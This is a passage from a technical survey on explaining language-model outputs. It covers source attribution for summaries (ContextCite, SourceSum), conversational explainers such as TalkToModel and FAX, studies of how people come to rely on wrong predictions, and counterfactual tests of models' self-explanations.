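Readers often want to know about one statement rather than the whole summary. The *ContextCite* method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, which fits a weighted sum to the results of random deletions, can score the source against a single sentence. It computes the probability of that sentence while keeping the earlier part of the summary fixed:

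$$p(r_i, \dots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Here $C$ is the source, $Q$ is the request and $r_i, \dots, r_j$ are the tokens of the sentence. The same deletions work for every sentence, so explanations after the first take very little computation.

The fitting procedure favors sums with few non-zero weights, so many scores are exactly zero. This suits statements that depend on only a handful of sentences. But a sentence that scores zero may still have had a slight influence, so a verbaliser should describe its effect as too small to detect.

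*ContextCite* removes each source sentence with probability one-half, so both copies of a repeated fact are missing from about a quarter of the altered texts. If we fit a plain weighted sum to the example of sentences A and B, each gets a weight of 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. But the sum predicts that removing one copy would do half as much damage as removing both, when it would do none.

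To check for this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few deletions, predicting their effects from the scores, and comparing the predicted order with the actual one. They call the resulting rank correlation the *linear datamodeling score*. If it is low, a verbaliser shouldn't add up the scores or use them to predict what would happen without a passage. It could remove the top few sentences in pairs instead.

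A sentence can have a high attribution score and still not be worth quoting. Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, used *ContextCite* to find the 30 sentences that most influenced a summary, then had the model write a better summary from them. With meeting transcripts, many of the selected sentences were uninformative. Highlights that the model wrote itself worked better because they could combine nearby remarks and preserve who had said what. With Qwen3-8B, the source supported 86% of the facts in summaries based on the model's highlights and 79% in those based on *ContextCite*. When explaining a meeting summary, the verbaliser may therefore need to add the speaker and topic from the transcript to a remark it quotes.

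### "This sentence comes from paragraph 3"

Support and influence give this explanation two meanings, and it can be true in one and false in the other. Here are two constructed summary sentences about the bridge:

| Summary sentence | Paragraph 3 of the source | Does paragraph 3 support it? | What happens without paragraph 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The supports are cracked." | "A second inspection confirmed that the supports were cracked." | Yes | Nothing, because paragraph 1 also reports the cracks |
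| "The supports will need replacing." | "Engineers think the supports may need replacing." | No, because "may" is weaker than "will" | The sentence becomes much less likely |

"Comes from paragraph 3" can mean that the paragraph confirms a statement or that the model needed the paragraph to produce it. Paragraph 3 confirms the statement about cracks, but the model didn't need the paragraph to produce that statement. The model did need paragraph 3 to produce the statement about replacing the supports, although the paragraph doesn't confirm it. A verbaliser can avoid the ambiguity by writing "paragraph 3 confirms this" for the first meaning and "without paragraph 3, the summary would probably have left this out" for the second.

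The most useful explanation of the statement about replacement would be that it depended on paragraph 3, but paragraph 3 is less certain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked answers to questions in a similar way, by finding the most influential sentences and then asking the same model whether those sentences supported its answer. Llama-3-8B distinguished right answers from wrong ones substantially better this way than when it reread the whole source. They didn't test the method on summaries, but a misread passage should cause the same mismatch between a summary and its source.

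A sentence in the source can influence a reply without supporting anything in it. In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid text in Wikipedia articles to make the model Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize them. For an article about Tupper Lake in New York, *ContextCite* gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire, rather than to the hidden text. Phi-3-mini refused to summarize this article even without the hidden text. A search for passages supporting the refusal would have found nothing, but a reader would need to know about the protester sentence to understand why the summary was missing.

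### Sentences that people would have left out

In *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization*, Suhara and Alikaniotis (2024) compared removal scores with human judgments of which article sentences the summaries came from. Expert annotators read each article and its summary and marked the article sentences that would be valuable in writing the summary. They then judged whether someone could write the summary from those sentences alone. The resulting collection is called SourceSum.

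The annotators answered that nobody could for 47% of the XSum summaries by the model PEGASUS, and that it was only partly possible for another 15%. For CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, 95% of the summaries passed. The difference probably comes from the training data. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and removes it from the source text, so the summary often contains details that the source text lacks. A system trained on these summaries can learn to add such details.

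Invented details in a summary are a problem for any explanation based on removal scores, because some passage will still have the highest score. An explanation such as "This detail comes from paragraph 3" would then wrongly attribute the invented detail to that passage. MExGen's tests and survey both used XSUM, although the researchers chose articles without obvious errors for the survey.

Suhara and Alikaniotis set aside the summaries that the annotators couldn't reconstruct and tested several ways of finding the marked sentences. Their removal method measures how much the summary's perplexity rises without a given sentence. The table shows the results for summaries by PEGASUS, where 1 would mean that all the marked sentences came first:

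| Method | XSum | CNN/*Daily Mail* |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.775 | 0.814 |
| Best similarity measure | 0.702 | 0.854 |
| Attention | 0.476 | 0.354 |
| Ranking by centrality, without seeing the summary | 0.530 | 0.423 |

Similarity performed best on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles because PEGASUS mostly copied its summaries from them. In those summaries, 3% of the words were new, compared with 24% on XSum. Attention did worse than a method that ignored the summary.

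The annotators marked what a person would have used, so this is a test of support, and similarity's success on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles doesn't show that it measures influence better. Another experiment shows how much support and influence can differ. Suhara and Alikaniotis deleted every sentence that the annotators considered unnecessary and had PEGASUS summarize the rest. On XSum, word overlap with the reference summaries (ROUGE-1) fell from 53.4 to 48.4, and some of the new summaries contained invented content. On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the score rose slightly, from 47.1 to 47.6.

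So on XSum, the supposedly unnecessary sentences influenced the summary. Suhara and Alikaniotis think they provide context that makes the model more confident. PEGASUS may also have done worse because a text with most of its sentences missing is unusual input. Either way, "the summary is based on these three sentences" could correctly identify the sentences that support the summary but misdescribe what the model used.

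### Source links for analysts

Many tools that link a summary to its source look only for supporting text. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) tested such links for analysts, who can't report anything without a source. The experiments were run in 2023 with GPT-3.5. A separate program linked each summary sentence to the three source sentences closest to it in meaning, without examining GPT-3.5. Analysts then judged whether the linked sentences supported or contradicted the summary.

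One study compared ordinary summaries with hybrid ones, for which a program selected important sentences and GPT-3.5 only rewrote them as a readable paragraph. On news articles, analysts marked a contradiction in 13.3% of their judgments of ordinary summaries and 5.6% of their judgments of hybrid ones. At least 74% of the hybrid sentences were fully supported on both news articles and reports about cyberattacks, but only 59% were on a mixture of social media posts and news about disasters.

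The hybrid had an easier test on the news articles because its links came from the extract, which was typically about five sentences long, so three links covered most of it. But with the hybrid, we can be certain without any attribution scores that text outside the extract didn't influence the rewriting, because GPT-3.5 never received it. That text may still have affected which sentences the program selected.

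Some of the contradictions came from faulty links. A correct summary sentence could be linked to a report from a different date, when the facts were different, and the explanation "this comes from the following report" would then make the sentence look wrong. Other contradictions were real errors. In one hybrid summary, GPT-3.5 changed the probability that a network had been compromised from "likely" to "highly likely". A similarity score would have had trouble detecting this change because the two sentences are almost the same.

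### Do source highlights help readers?

Norkute and colleagues tested two kinds of highlights on two legal editors. Highlights based on attention come closer to showing which source text influenced the summary, while those based on shared wording come closer to showing which text supports it. The attention highlights saved the editors more time, although attention was a poor guide to sources in SourceSum.

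In *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized study of highlights shown next to a machine-written summary of a legal complaint. The highlights had no effect on how participants divided their time. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since people can finish sooner while dividing their time the same way, but it is a reason not to expect large benefits from highlights in general.

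These studies and the MExGen survey all used highlights, which mark a passage as important without explaining in what sense. No participant read a sentence such as "without paragraph 3, the summary would probably have left this out". A direct test would give some readers that sentence and others a highlighted paragraph 3, then ask both groups what the summary would say without the paragraph and whether the paragraph shows that the summary's statement is true.

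## Answering follow-up questions about a prediction

A written explanation often leads to another question. Someone who learns that the word "refund" counted toward a label may want to know what would happen without it, or whether it matters in other messages. Conversational explainers let people type such questions and get answers in sentences. Most of them explain a separate classifier's predictions, which is a different task from tracing a claim that the chatbot itself made.

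### Turning a question into an operation

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known system for answering follow-up questions about a prediction, built for classifiers that work on tables. A language model called T5 first translates the user's question into a short command in a formal language. A program then runs the command on the classifier and puts the result into a template. T5 doesn't write the reply, so it can't alter the numbers.

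Commands can select cases, change a feature, make predictions, list the top features and find patterns in the classifier's errors. While T5 writes a command, the program blocks every token that would break the grammar. This ensures the command can run, but it may still be the wrong one. For follow-up questions, a special command looks up the selection used earlier. For example, if a user asks about patients over 30 and then asks "which two features are more important for these people?", the program keeps the age limit.

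TalkToModel also compares attribution methods before it answers. It computes scores with several versions of LIME and one of SHAP, slightly changes the features each ranks highest, and uses the scores whose top features affect the prediction most.

*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the design to text classifiers, with word scores from integrated gradients. The system prompts the user for clarification when several operations fit a question or when the user hasn't specified a text.

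As a constructed example, suppose a classifier reads the message "I have waited three weeks for my refund and nobody will call me back" and labels it a complaint, with a probability of 0.91. Each word's score is the fall in that probability when the word is missing. A user asks three questions:

| Question | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which three words mattered most here? | List the top three words in this message | "nobody" 0.30, "waited" 0.22, "refund" 0.12 |
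| What if you take out that last word? | Predict again without "refund" | Complaint, 0.79 |
| Why does it matter? | None available | None |

Templates can turn the first two results into correct replies:

> The words with the highest scores in this message are "nobody", "waited" and "refund".

> Without "refund", the probability that this is a complaint falls from 0.91 to 0.79.

### Wrong operation, wrong word, invented reason

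InterroLang has one operation for the top words in a single text and another for the top words in the whole dataset. If the parser mistakes a question about one text for a question about the dataset, the reply will list words that matter across all the texts. Every score in the reply will be correct, so checking the reply against the scores won't reveal the mistake. The user might notice a word that isn't in the text, but with tabular data every case has the same features, so nothing in the reply will look out of place.

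Even without a parser, people can confuse the feature that matters most across all predictions with the one that matters most for a single prediction. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, asked five people with healthcare backgrounds which feature contributed most to one patient's predicted heart disease. Using a dashboard of charts, all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients. Using a chat interface and given a different patient, four of the five named the right feature.

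The second question in the example is ambiguous because the last word is "refund" in the reply but "back" in the message. If the system picked "back", it might reply "Without it, the probability falls from 0.91 to 0.90", and the user would conclude that "refund" hardly matters. A template that repeats the word instead of saying "it" makes the error visible. InterroLang takes "it" or "this sample" to mean the text mentioned most recently, which fails if the user means an earlier one. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a conversation in which TalkToModel misunderstood what "it" referred to and gave a wrong answer.

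The third question has no answer in the scores. They show that the probability falls without "refund", but not why the classifier responds to the word. A language model that answers freely might still write this:

> "Refund" matters because customers who want their money back are usually unhappy, and the classifier has learned this.

That may be true, but the classifier might instead have learned the link because the shop's staff filed everything from its refund form under complaints. The scores would look the same either way. GPT-3.5 added similar associations unasked when it described word scores, and a language model is even more likely to supply a reason when the user has asked for one.

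Some follow-up questions can't be answered from the scores but are easy to answer by running the classifier again. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) includes a sample conversation about a refused loan, where an income of $28,000 has a SHAP value of −0.25. The system tells the applicant that with a higher income this value "would likely be less negative or even positive". The table of SHAP values has no entry for any other income, so this is a guess. TalkToModel would change the income and report the new prediction.

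A better reply to the question about "refund" would separate what the system can compute from what it can't:

> The scores don't show why the classifier responds to "refund". I can try other words in its place or find similar messages in the training data.

### Letting a language model write the replies

Nguyen and colleagues replaced TalkToModel's parser and templates with a single language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. The model chooses one of eleven functions, fills in the details from the conversation and uses the result to write a reply. It chose the right function 86% of the time for single questions, some of them from the dataset *CoXQL* (2024), and 88% to 96% of the time in longer conversations.

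TalkToModel's best parser got 64% to 77% of commands right, depending on the dataset, but only 24% to 51% of those whose structure did not appear in its training examples. InterroLang's best parser got 79% to 84% of the questions from its user study right. These older tests were stricter because the whole command had to match, while Nguyen and colleagues counted only the choice of function. Their newer system is probably better at parsing, but the figures don't show by how much.

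The disadvantage is that the language model can now misstate a correct result, an error that templates avoid. In two test sets, 91.5% and 93.6% of its replies were faithful to the function's output.

In 2025, Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, compared the two kinds of reply directly. They took 20 excerpts from real conversations about credit and diabetes predictions and had GPT write an alternative to each template reply. The prompt contained the earlier conversation and the explanation data, with an instruction not to invent anything. Nine experts and eleven laypeople rated the replies from 1 to 5, though not everyone rated every excerpt:

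| | Experts: template | Experts: GPT | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP replies only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

The SHAP replies were the worst because GPT sometimes got the direction of the scores wrong. The system's designers had flipped the bar chart for some predictions to make it easier for people to read, but GPT interpreted the colors in the usual way even though the prompt explained the change. Laypeople still preferred GPT's SHAP replies to the templates.

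The raters agreed very little about factual correctness, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The gap of more than two points in the experts' ratings of the SHAP replies is harder to dismiss. Some of GPT's advantage in usefulness may come from the templates' wording, which Feustel and colleagues describe as sometimes technical and unpolished.

### Getting correct answers about the model

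Conversation helps people find information. Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel on 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with training in machine learning. Each person answered five questions about a diabetes classifier with TalkToModel and five similar ones with a dashboard. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
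| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers that were correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: answers that were correct | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question, both groups | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

Most of the healthcare workers found TalkToModel easier to use (82%) and would rather use it in future (73%). The machine-learning group also found it easier (85%), but only 54% would rather use it in future. One of them preferred to look at the data directly instead of getting an answer within seconds.

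Almost half of the errors with the dashboard came from two questions about the top features for a single patient. Answering them took several steps, including opening the right tab and choosing the right patient. The study therefore mainly shows that typing a question is easier than finding the right chart.

TalkToModel did much worse in a later study. Nguyen and colleagues had 30 laypeople use TalkToModel and their own version of it with the same diabetes data and explanation methods. Participants answered 59.0% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 92.1% with the new version, and 80% preferred the new version. Some questions deliberately required several turns, which the older parser handles worst. An explainer can therefore do well on single questions and still fail when users follow up.

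InterroLang's results are harder to interpret. Ten students rated how helpful its replies were, and 62.5% of the ratings for free-text reasons were positive, compared with 42% for word scores. But a separate language model wrote those reasons without inspecting the classifier. In another test, six people, four of whom had co-written the paper, guessed the classifier's label from explanations. They were right 95% of the time with free-text reasons and 91% with word scores. A reason that argues for a label can easily give the label away, so this test is weak evidence of how well the participants understood the classifier.

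### Accepting wrong predictions

The system could look up the answers to all of these questions. In practice, people also have to decide whether to believe a prediction, and a clear explanation may make a wrong prediction more convincing.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, ran the main experiment on this, with 306 participants. Each person judged ten loan applicants, first alone and then after seeing an AI prediction, which was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a scripted chat with buttons, or a chat with GPT-4. The results below are averages across participants:

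| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Switched after first disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Accepted a correct prediction after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Final answer was correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |

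Resistance to wrong predictions (fourth row) fell by about half with the dashboard and was lowest with GPT-4. Final answers did not differ significantly in accuracy, because people accepted more correct predictions as well as more wrong ones. A fifth group used a scripted chat that also referred to the participant's own reasons, but it did not help significantly.

Most of the harm in this experiment came from adding explanations at all. The harm was significantly greater with GPT-4 than with the dashboard, but He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans for the study. Each person also saw only about three wrong predictions, so the averages in the fourth row depend on few decisions. The abstract reports better understanding and higher trust with conversation than with the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant. The features the GPT-4 group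 gave as reasons for their decisions also matched the SHAP ranking least well.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found much the same without a conversation. People who saw only a prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some cases more. They did not meaningfully improve average accuracy.

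Other evidence suggests that explanations can help people decide when to rely on an AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. When they saw only the AI's prediction, they agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. When they also saw explanations from a language model, they agreed with 89.2% of the correct answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, which still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

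The difference may be that an LSAT question contains everything readers need to judge an argument about its answer, so they can spot a wrong answer when the argument for it is bad. Neither a loan applicant's details nor a list of important features settles whether the person will repay. If this explains the difference, attribution scores are a risky basis for persuasion, because they explain a prediction without giving any evidence that it is correct.

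Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, found neither harm nor benefit from conversation. They gave 42 people a deliberately weakened model that predicted bicycle rentals, with charts of how each feature affected its predictions. Half could ask a language model about the charts, and the others had a fixed page of questions and answers. After practising with feedback, participants made new predictions without the language model or the page.

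Both groups predicted more accurately than the model, whose average error was 121 rentals. The average error was 101 for the chat group and 98 for the fixed-page group. On questions about where the model went wrong, the chat group got 34% right and the fixed-page group 31%. None of the differences was significant. Participants knew the model was flawed and had seen it fail, which may have kept them from trusting it too much. They also made little use of either the chat or the fixed page, which weakens the comparison.

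### Testing the safeguards

One remedy is to withhold the results from the language model. In the system that Barbu and colleagues tested, the model chooses functions and describes what it is about to do, and fixed templates then show the output. The model can't alter the scores because it never receives them, and the user can see which function it chose. But it receives only the user's earlier questions and the commands it wrote, so it would have no record that "refund" was the last word in a list. A separate program would have to keep track of such references.

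This design also needs a language model that recognizes when to ask for more information or decline. Barbu and colleagues tested six models on 343 conversational turns. A turn counted as correct only if the model called exactly the right functions, or none when it should have asked or declined:

| Kind of turn | Number of turns | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers back to something mentioned earlier | 38 | 95% | 61% |
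| Leaves out necessary information | 34 | 91% | 50% |
| Conflicts with the earlier conversation | 15 | 87% | 13% |
| Asks for something the system can't do | 25 | 92% | 64% |

When the user hadn't named a patient, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes chose patient 0 or 1 without saying so, so the user would get a correct explanation for the wrong patient. One version of Gemma 4 was best at declining, but it handled only 71% of references to earlier turns correctly. A more cautious model may therefore also refuse questions that the system could answer.

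"Why does it matter?" is probably harder to decline than the requests in this benchmark, which included questions about treatment. Explainers usually have a function that returns attribution scores for "why" questions, so the system could easily treat this one as supported and show the same list again.

The user study for this system can't show whether such restrictions reduce reliance on wrong predictions. It had five participants, and their median trust ratings were the same for the chat and the dashboard. One participant thought Gemini, which ran the chat, was the model that predicted heart disease. Labeling the classifier and the chat separately would be an easy improvement.

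Another remedy is to test each claim on the model before showing it to the user. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FAX that does this. A language model drafts an explanation, splits it into claims, and then changes the input in ways that should alter the decision if a claim is true. If the decision doesn't change as predicted, FAX removes or rewrites the claim.

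Researchers tested FAX on programs that play Crafter, a survival game. The programs had different goals, so general knowledge of the game wasn't enough to explain their moves. The language model that wrote the explanations also used each one to predict what the program would do in five altered situations, and the researchers ran the program to check the predictions. Predictions from FAX's explanations were right 46% of the time, compared with 17% when FAX skipped its tests and 18% when the language model was just asked to reflect on its draft and rewrite it. All three versions scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for fluency, so fluency didn't indicate which explanations were accurate.

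On three well-known tables, including the diabetes data, a language model with no access to the classifier's behavior scored 0.74, ahead of FAX (0.70) and TalkToModel (0.65; chance was 0.5). It could often guess what an ordinary classifier would do with such familiar data. When Kim and colleagues retrained a classifier that predicts criminal reoffending without its most important feature, the number of prior crimes, the language model's score on that data fell from 0.78 to 0.54. Invented reasons may therefore sound right and even predict well until the classifier behaves unusually, which is when people most need an explanation.

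FAX used about 39,000 tokens per question, compared with 15,000 without the tests, and nobody has tested its explanations on people. It also can't answer every "why" question. Replacing "refund" with "money back" could show whether the classifier responds to the meaning or only to the word, but such tests could not show that the shop's refund form had caused the link.

Showing the scores beside the text would at least let users notice a reversed sign or a missing word. None of the experiments here compared the same reply with and without its scores, so the effect on reliance is unknown. The closest evidence is an earlier study, described in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Unlike sources, scores can't show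 that an answer is wrong, only what influenced it, so they might not work as well.

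## Comparing written-up scores with the model's own explanation

Asking a chatbot to explain its own answer takes far less computation than scoring the input and writing up the scores. The chatbot's explanation can also include conditions and exceptions that a table of scores doesn't contain. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues had models rank the passages behind their own summaries, the rankings did worse than measured scores, but a ranking is only one part of an explanation. Comparing whole explanations requires a test that works for any text, whether it comes from a template or from the model, and several recent studies use prediction as that test.

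### Predicting the answer to a new question

In counterfactual simulation, a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a new, related question, and guesses how the model will answer the new one. The predictor can be a person or another language model. It guesses once without an explanation of the first answer and once with it, and the gain is the difference in accuracy:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

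Some of GPT-3.5's descriptions of film reviews gave the result away. That is harder here because the explanation is about a different answer from the one the predictor has to guess. But the gain includes any help the explanation provides, even help that isn't information about the model.

As a constructed example, suppose that a model answers questions about the Mill Street bridge and has a fault: when a question asks for a date, it always gives the last date in the article. Asked when the second inspection took place, it correctly answers "May". The new question is when engineers first found cracks. The right answer is March, but this model will answer "May" again. Here are two explanations of its first answer:

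> Engineers found cracks in March, and a second inspection in May confirmed them.

> I gave the last date in the article.

The explanation with both dates would help someone who hasn't read the article answer the new question correctly, and so predict the answer of any model that reads well. Here it leads to the wrong prediction, while the explanation about the last date leads to the right one because it describes what this model does. But on questions the model gets right, a list of facts from the article could improve predictions as much as a description of the model.

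### Quoted sentences and step-by-step reasoning

Hong and Roth ran this test on 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage. Some questions closely resemble answerable ones but have no answer in the passage, and the model should reply "NA" to these. Three small open models answered the questions, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers.

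Hong and Roth scored each passage with MExGen, and a template quoted the top sentence, the top word or both. GPT-4o-mini also rewrote the same evidence as one fluent sentence. The models explained themselves in two ways, with a short justification after the answer or with step-by-step reasoning before it. The table shows the gain in exact matches with the model's answer, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
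|---|---|---|---|
| Template: top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template: top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Template: top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The sentence template scored 7 to 14 points higher than the models' own justifications and 7 to 9 points lower than their reasoning. Single words were useless because learning that the most important word was "Arthur", for example, hardly helps anyone predict the answer to a different question.

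### What the rewrite left out

The rewrite did badly even though it used the same evidence as the templates. In one example, the model was first asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805 and answered Arthur Woolf. The top sentence mentions the patent and also says that in 1804 Woolf had invented a way to reduce heating and cooling, but the rewrite kept only the patent. Fifteen of its 26 words were in phrases such as "the model appears to rely on the information that", and it referred to "the important sentence", which the predictor could not see. A predictor could answer a new question about 1804 from the quotation but not from the rewrite.

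GPT-4o-mini followed its instructions to write one concise sentence on why the model gave this answer, so it dropped whatever didn't bear on that answer, including details that a different question might require. The rewrite is faithful to the scores and may well be easier to read, but it contains less information.

Lost detail can't be the whole reason, though, because adding the top word to the full quotation nearly halved the gain for Llama without removing any detail. The gains also depended heavily on the predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama's answers, the quoted sentence produced a gain of only 3.9 points, with or without the top word, and the rewrite produced a gain of 0.6. Given the rewrites, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini agreed on whether Llama would reply "NA" in only 17% of cases, largely because DeepSeek-R1 predicted "NA" much more often. Some of the gap between the quotation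 and the rewrite may therefore reflect how GPT-5-mini predicts "NA". Quoted sentences beat rewrites with both predictors, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### Facts about the passage

In Hong and Roth's formal description of the test, the predictor receives the passage, but the prompts printed in their paper don't include it. They contain the two questions, the first answer and, in the second round, the explanation. An explanation that quotes the passage therefore gives the predictor text it otherwise lacks. Quoting the top three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, which fits this reading.

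As a control, they replaced Llama's top sentence with a random one, and the gain fell from 16.9 to 4.5, so the choice of sentence matters. But two questions about one passage may well concern the same sentence, especially when one is an unanswerable near copy of the other. That makes the sentence behind the first answer a good place to look for the second. Picking the sentence most similar to the first question might have worked as well without examining Llama at all, but the study did not include that control.

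The same doubt applies to the models' reasoning. One new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the model's reasoning, the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The predictor correctly changed its guess from a year to "NA", but any careful reader of the passage would have answered "NA" without that reasoning.

In another case, the new question was who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. The reasoning included the detail that El Temür had supposedly poisoned a different man, Kusala. The predictor changed its guess from El Temür to "NA", which looks like the right answer if Kusala was the victim. But the model answered "El Temür", so the explanation made the prediction wrong even though it gave the predictor more information about the passage.

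To find out how much of the gain was specific to one model, Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning while it predicted another's answers. The gain from Llama's reasoning fell from 24.0 points for Llama itself to an average of 18.2 for the other two. This makes the loss look larger than it is, because Mistral's answers were harder to predict even with its own reasoning. Reading down each column gives a fairer comparison:

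| Reasoning written by | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | **24.0** | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | **18.4** | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | **22.3** |

A model's own reasoning was always the most useful, but only by 0.4 to 5.0 points. Another model's reasoning provided 79% to 98% of the gain. Some of this shared gain might still come from information about the model, since similar models share habits, but most of it probably comes from information about the passage. The small lead is also hard to interpret, because the other model may have given a different answer to the first question.

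Hong and Roth didn't do the same for the templates. On SQuAD, the three models would often depend on the sentence containing the answer, so quoting another model's top sentence might work almost as well.

### Training a student on the explanations

Hong and Roth also tested the explanations by training a smaller model, the student, to imitate the answers of the model under study, the teacher. One version of the student learned only from the teacher's answers. Another learned from the explanations as well, by minimizing

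$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the student gives a higher probability to the teacher's text, and $\lambda$ sets how much the explanations count. Both versions then answered new questions without seeing any explanation by the teacher. The gain is how much more often the student trained on explanations matched the teacher.

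The templates, which had done well with GPT-5-mini, made almost no difference here, with gains of −1.0 to 0.2 points across the three teachers. Reasoning still helped, by 15.3 points with Llama as the teacher and 3.3 with Mistral. Justifications after the answer added 0.5 points with Llama and 4.3 with Mistral, where they did slightly better than reasoning.

Hong and Roth conclude that one test measures immediate help and the other measures a lesson that a student can learn. A simpler reason the tests also disagree about templates is that the student always had the passage, so quoting a sentence from it added little. At least for Llama, the reasoning must have contained more than quotations. But a small student may learn from good reasoning how to read passages in general, not how Llama reads them. Training it on a different model's reasoning would distinguish between these two possibilities.

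### "I include the key event"

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so a test for summaries has to check something looser. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, had GPT-4 Turbo summarize news articles and explain what a summary should include. They split each explanation into points, such as "key event and its timing", and had GPT-4 Turbo write new articles that the explanation would apply to. Student annotators then checked GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of the new articles. If all the points occur in the new article, then

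$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of points that the new summary covers}}{\text{number of points in the explanation}}$$

*Generality* is one minus the average similarity of the new articles, so it is high if the explanation applies to very different articles. Limpijankit and colleagues did the same with medical advice, where the explanation links a patient's symptoms to suggested next steps.

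| Task | When the model explained | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the summary | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| News summaries | After the summary | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Medical advice | Before the advice | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Medical advice | After the advice | 0.59 | 0.26 |

Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that models explain their summaries reliably but not their medical advice. The news result is less impressive than it looks, because almost any competent summary of a news story covers the key event. GPT-4 Turbo was told to write abstract explanations and warned of a heavy penalty for being too specific, and it then wrote the test articles to suit those explanations. The researchers did not measure how well someone could predict the summaries without an explanation, or check whether GPT-4 Turbo's explanations fitted other models' summaries equally well.

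That second check would be easy to run. If Llama's summaries covered the same points just as often, "I include the key event" would be true of GPT-4 Turbo but not specific to it. For the bridge article, that explanation correctly predicts that the summary will mention the closure. "I leave out objections from the people affected" would predict that the summary omits the shopkeepers' request. This explanation would be false of many other summarizers, so confirming it would teach us something about GPT-4 Turbo in particular.

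Not all the points are so empty. According to some explanations, the summary includes quotations or related earlier events, which a short summary could easily omit. Nor is precision automatically high. In a larger evaluation with GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator, precision for news ranged from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 to 0.93 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The low precision for medical advice is also hard to interpret. The new question had to contain the same symptoms, but it could add details that change the advice. In an example by Limpijankit and colleagues, a person with chest pain during exercise might first be told to warm up properly. If the person also mentions a new high-caffeine supplement, the sensible advice is to stop taking it. An explanation of the earlier advice would then score badly even if it was accurate. GPT-4 Turbo also split only 57% of the medical explanations into points correctly,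 compared with 96% for news.

As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo produce new outputs with the original explanation in the prompt, and precision rose to 1.00. So the measure gives a high score when an output follows the explanation, but this doesn't show that the same advice would suit the new patient.

### Evidence that self-explanations do help

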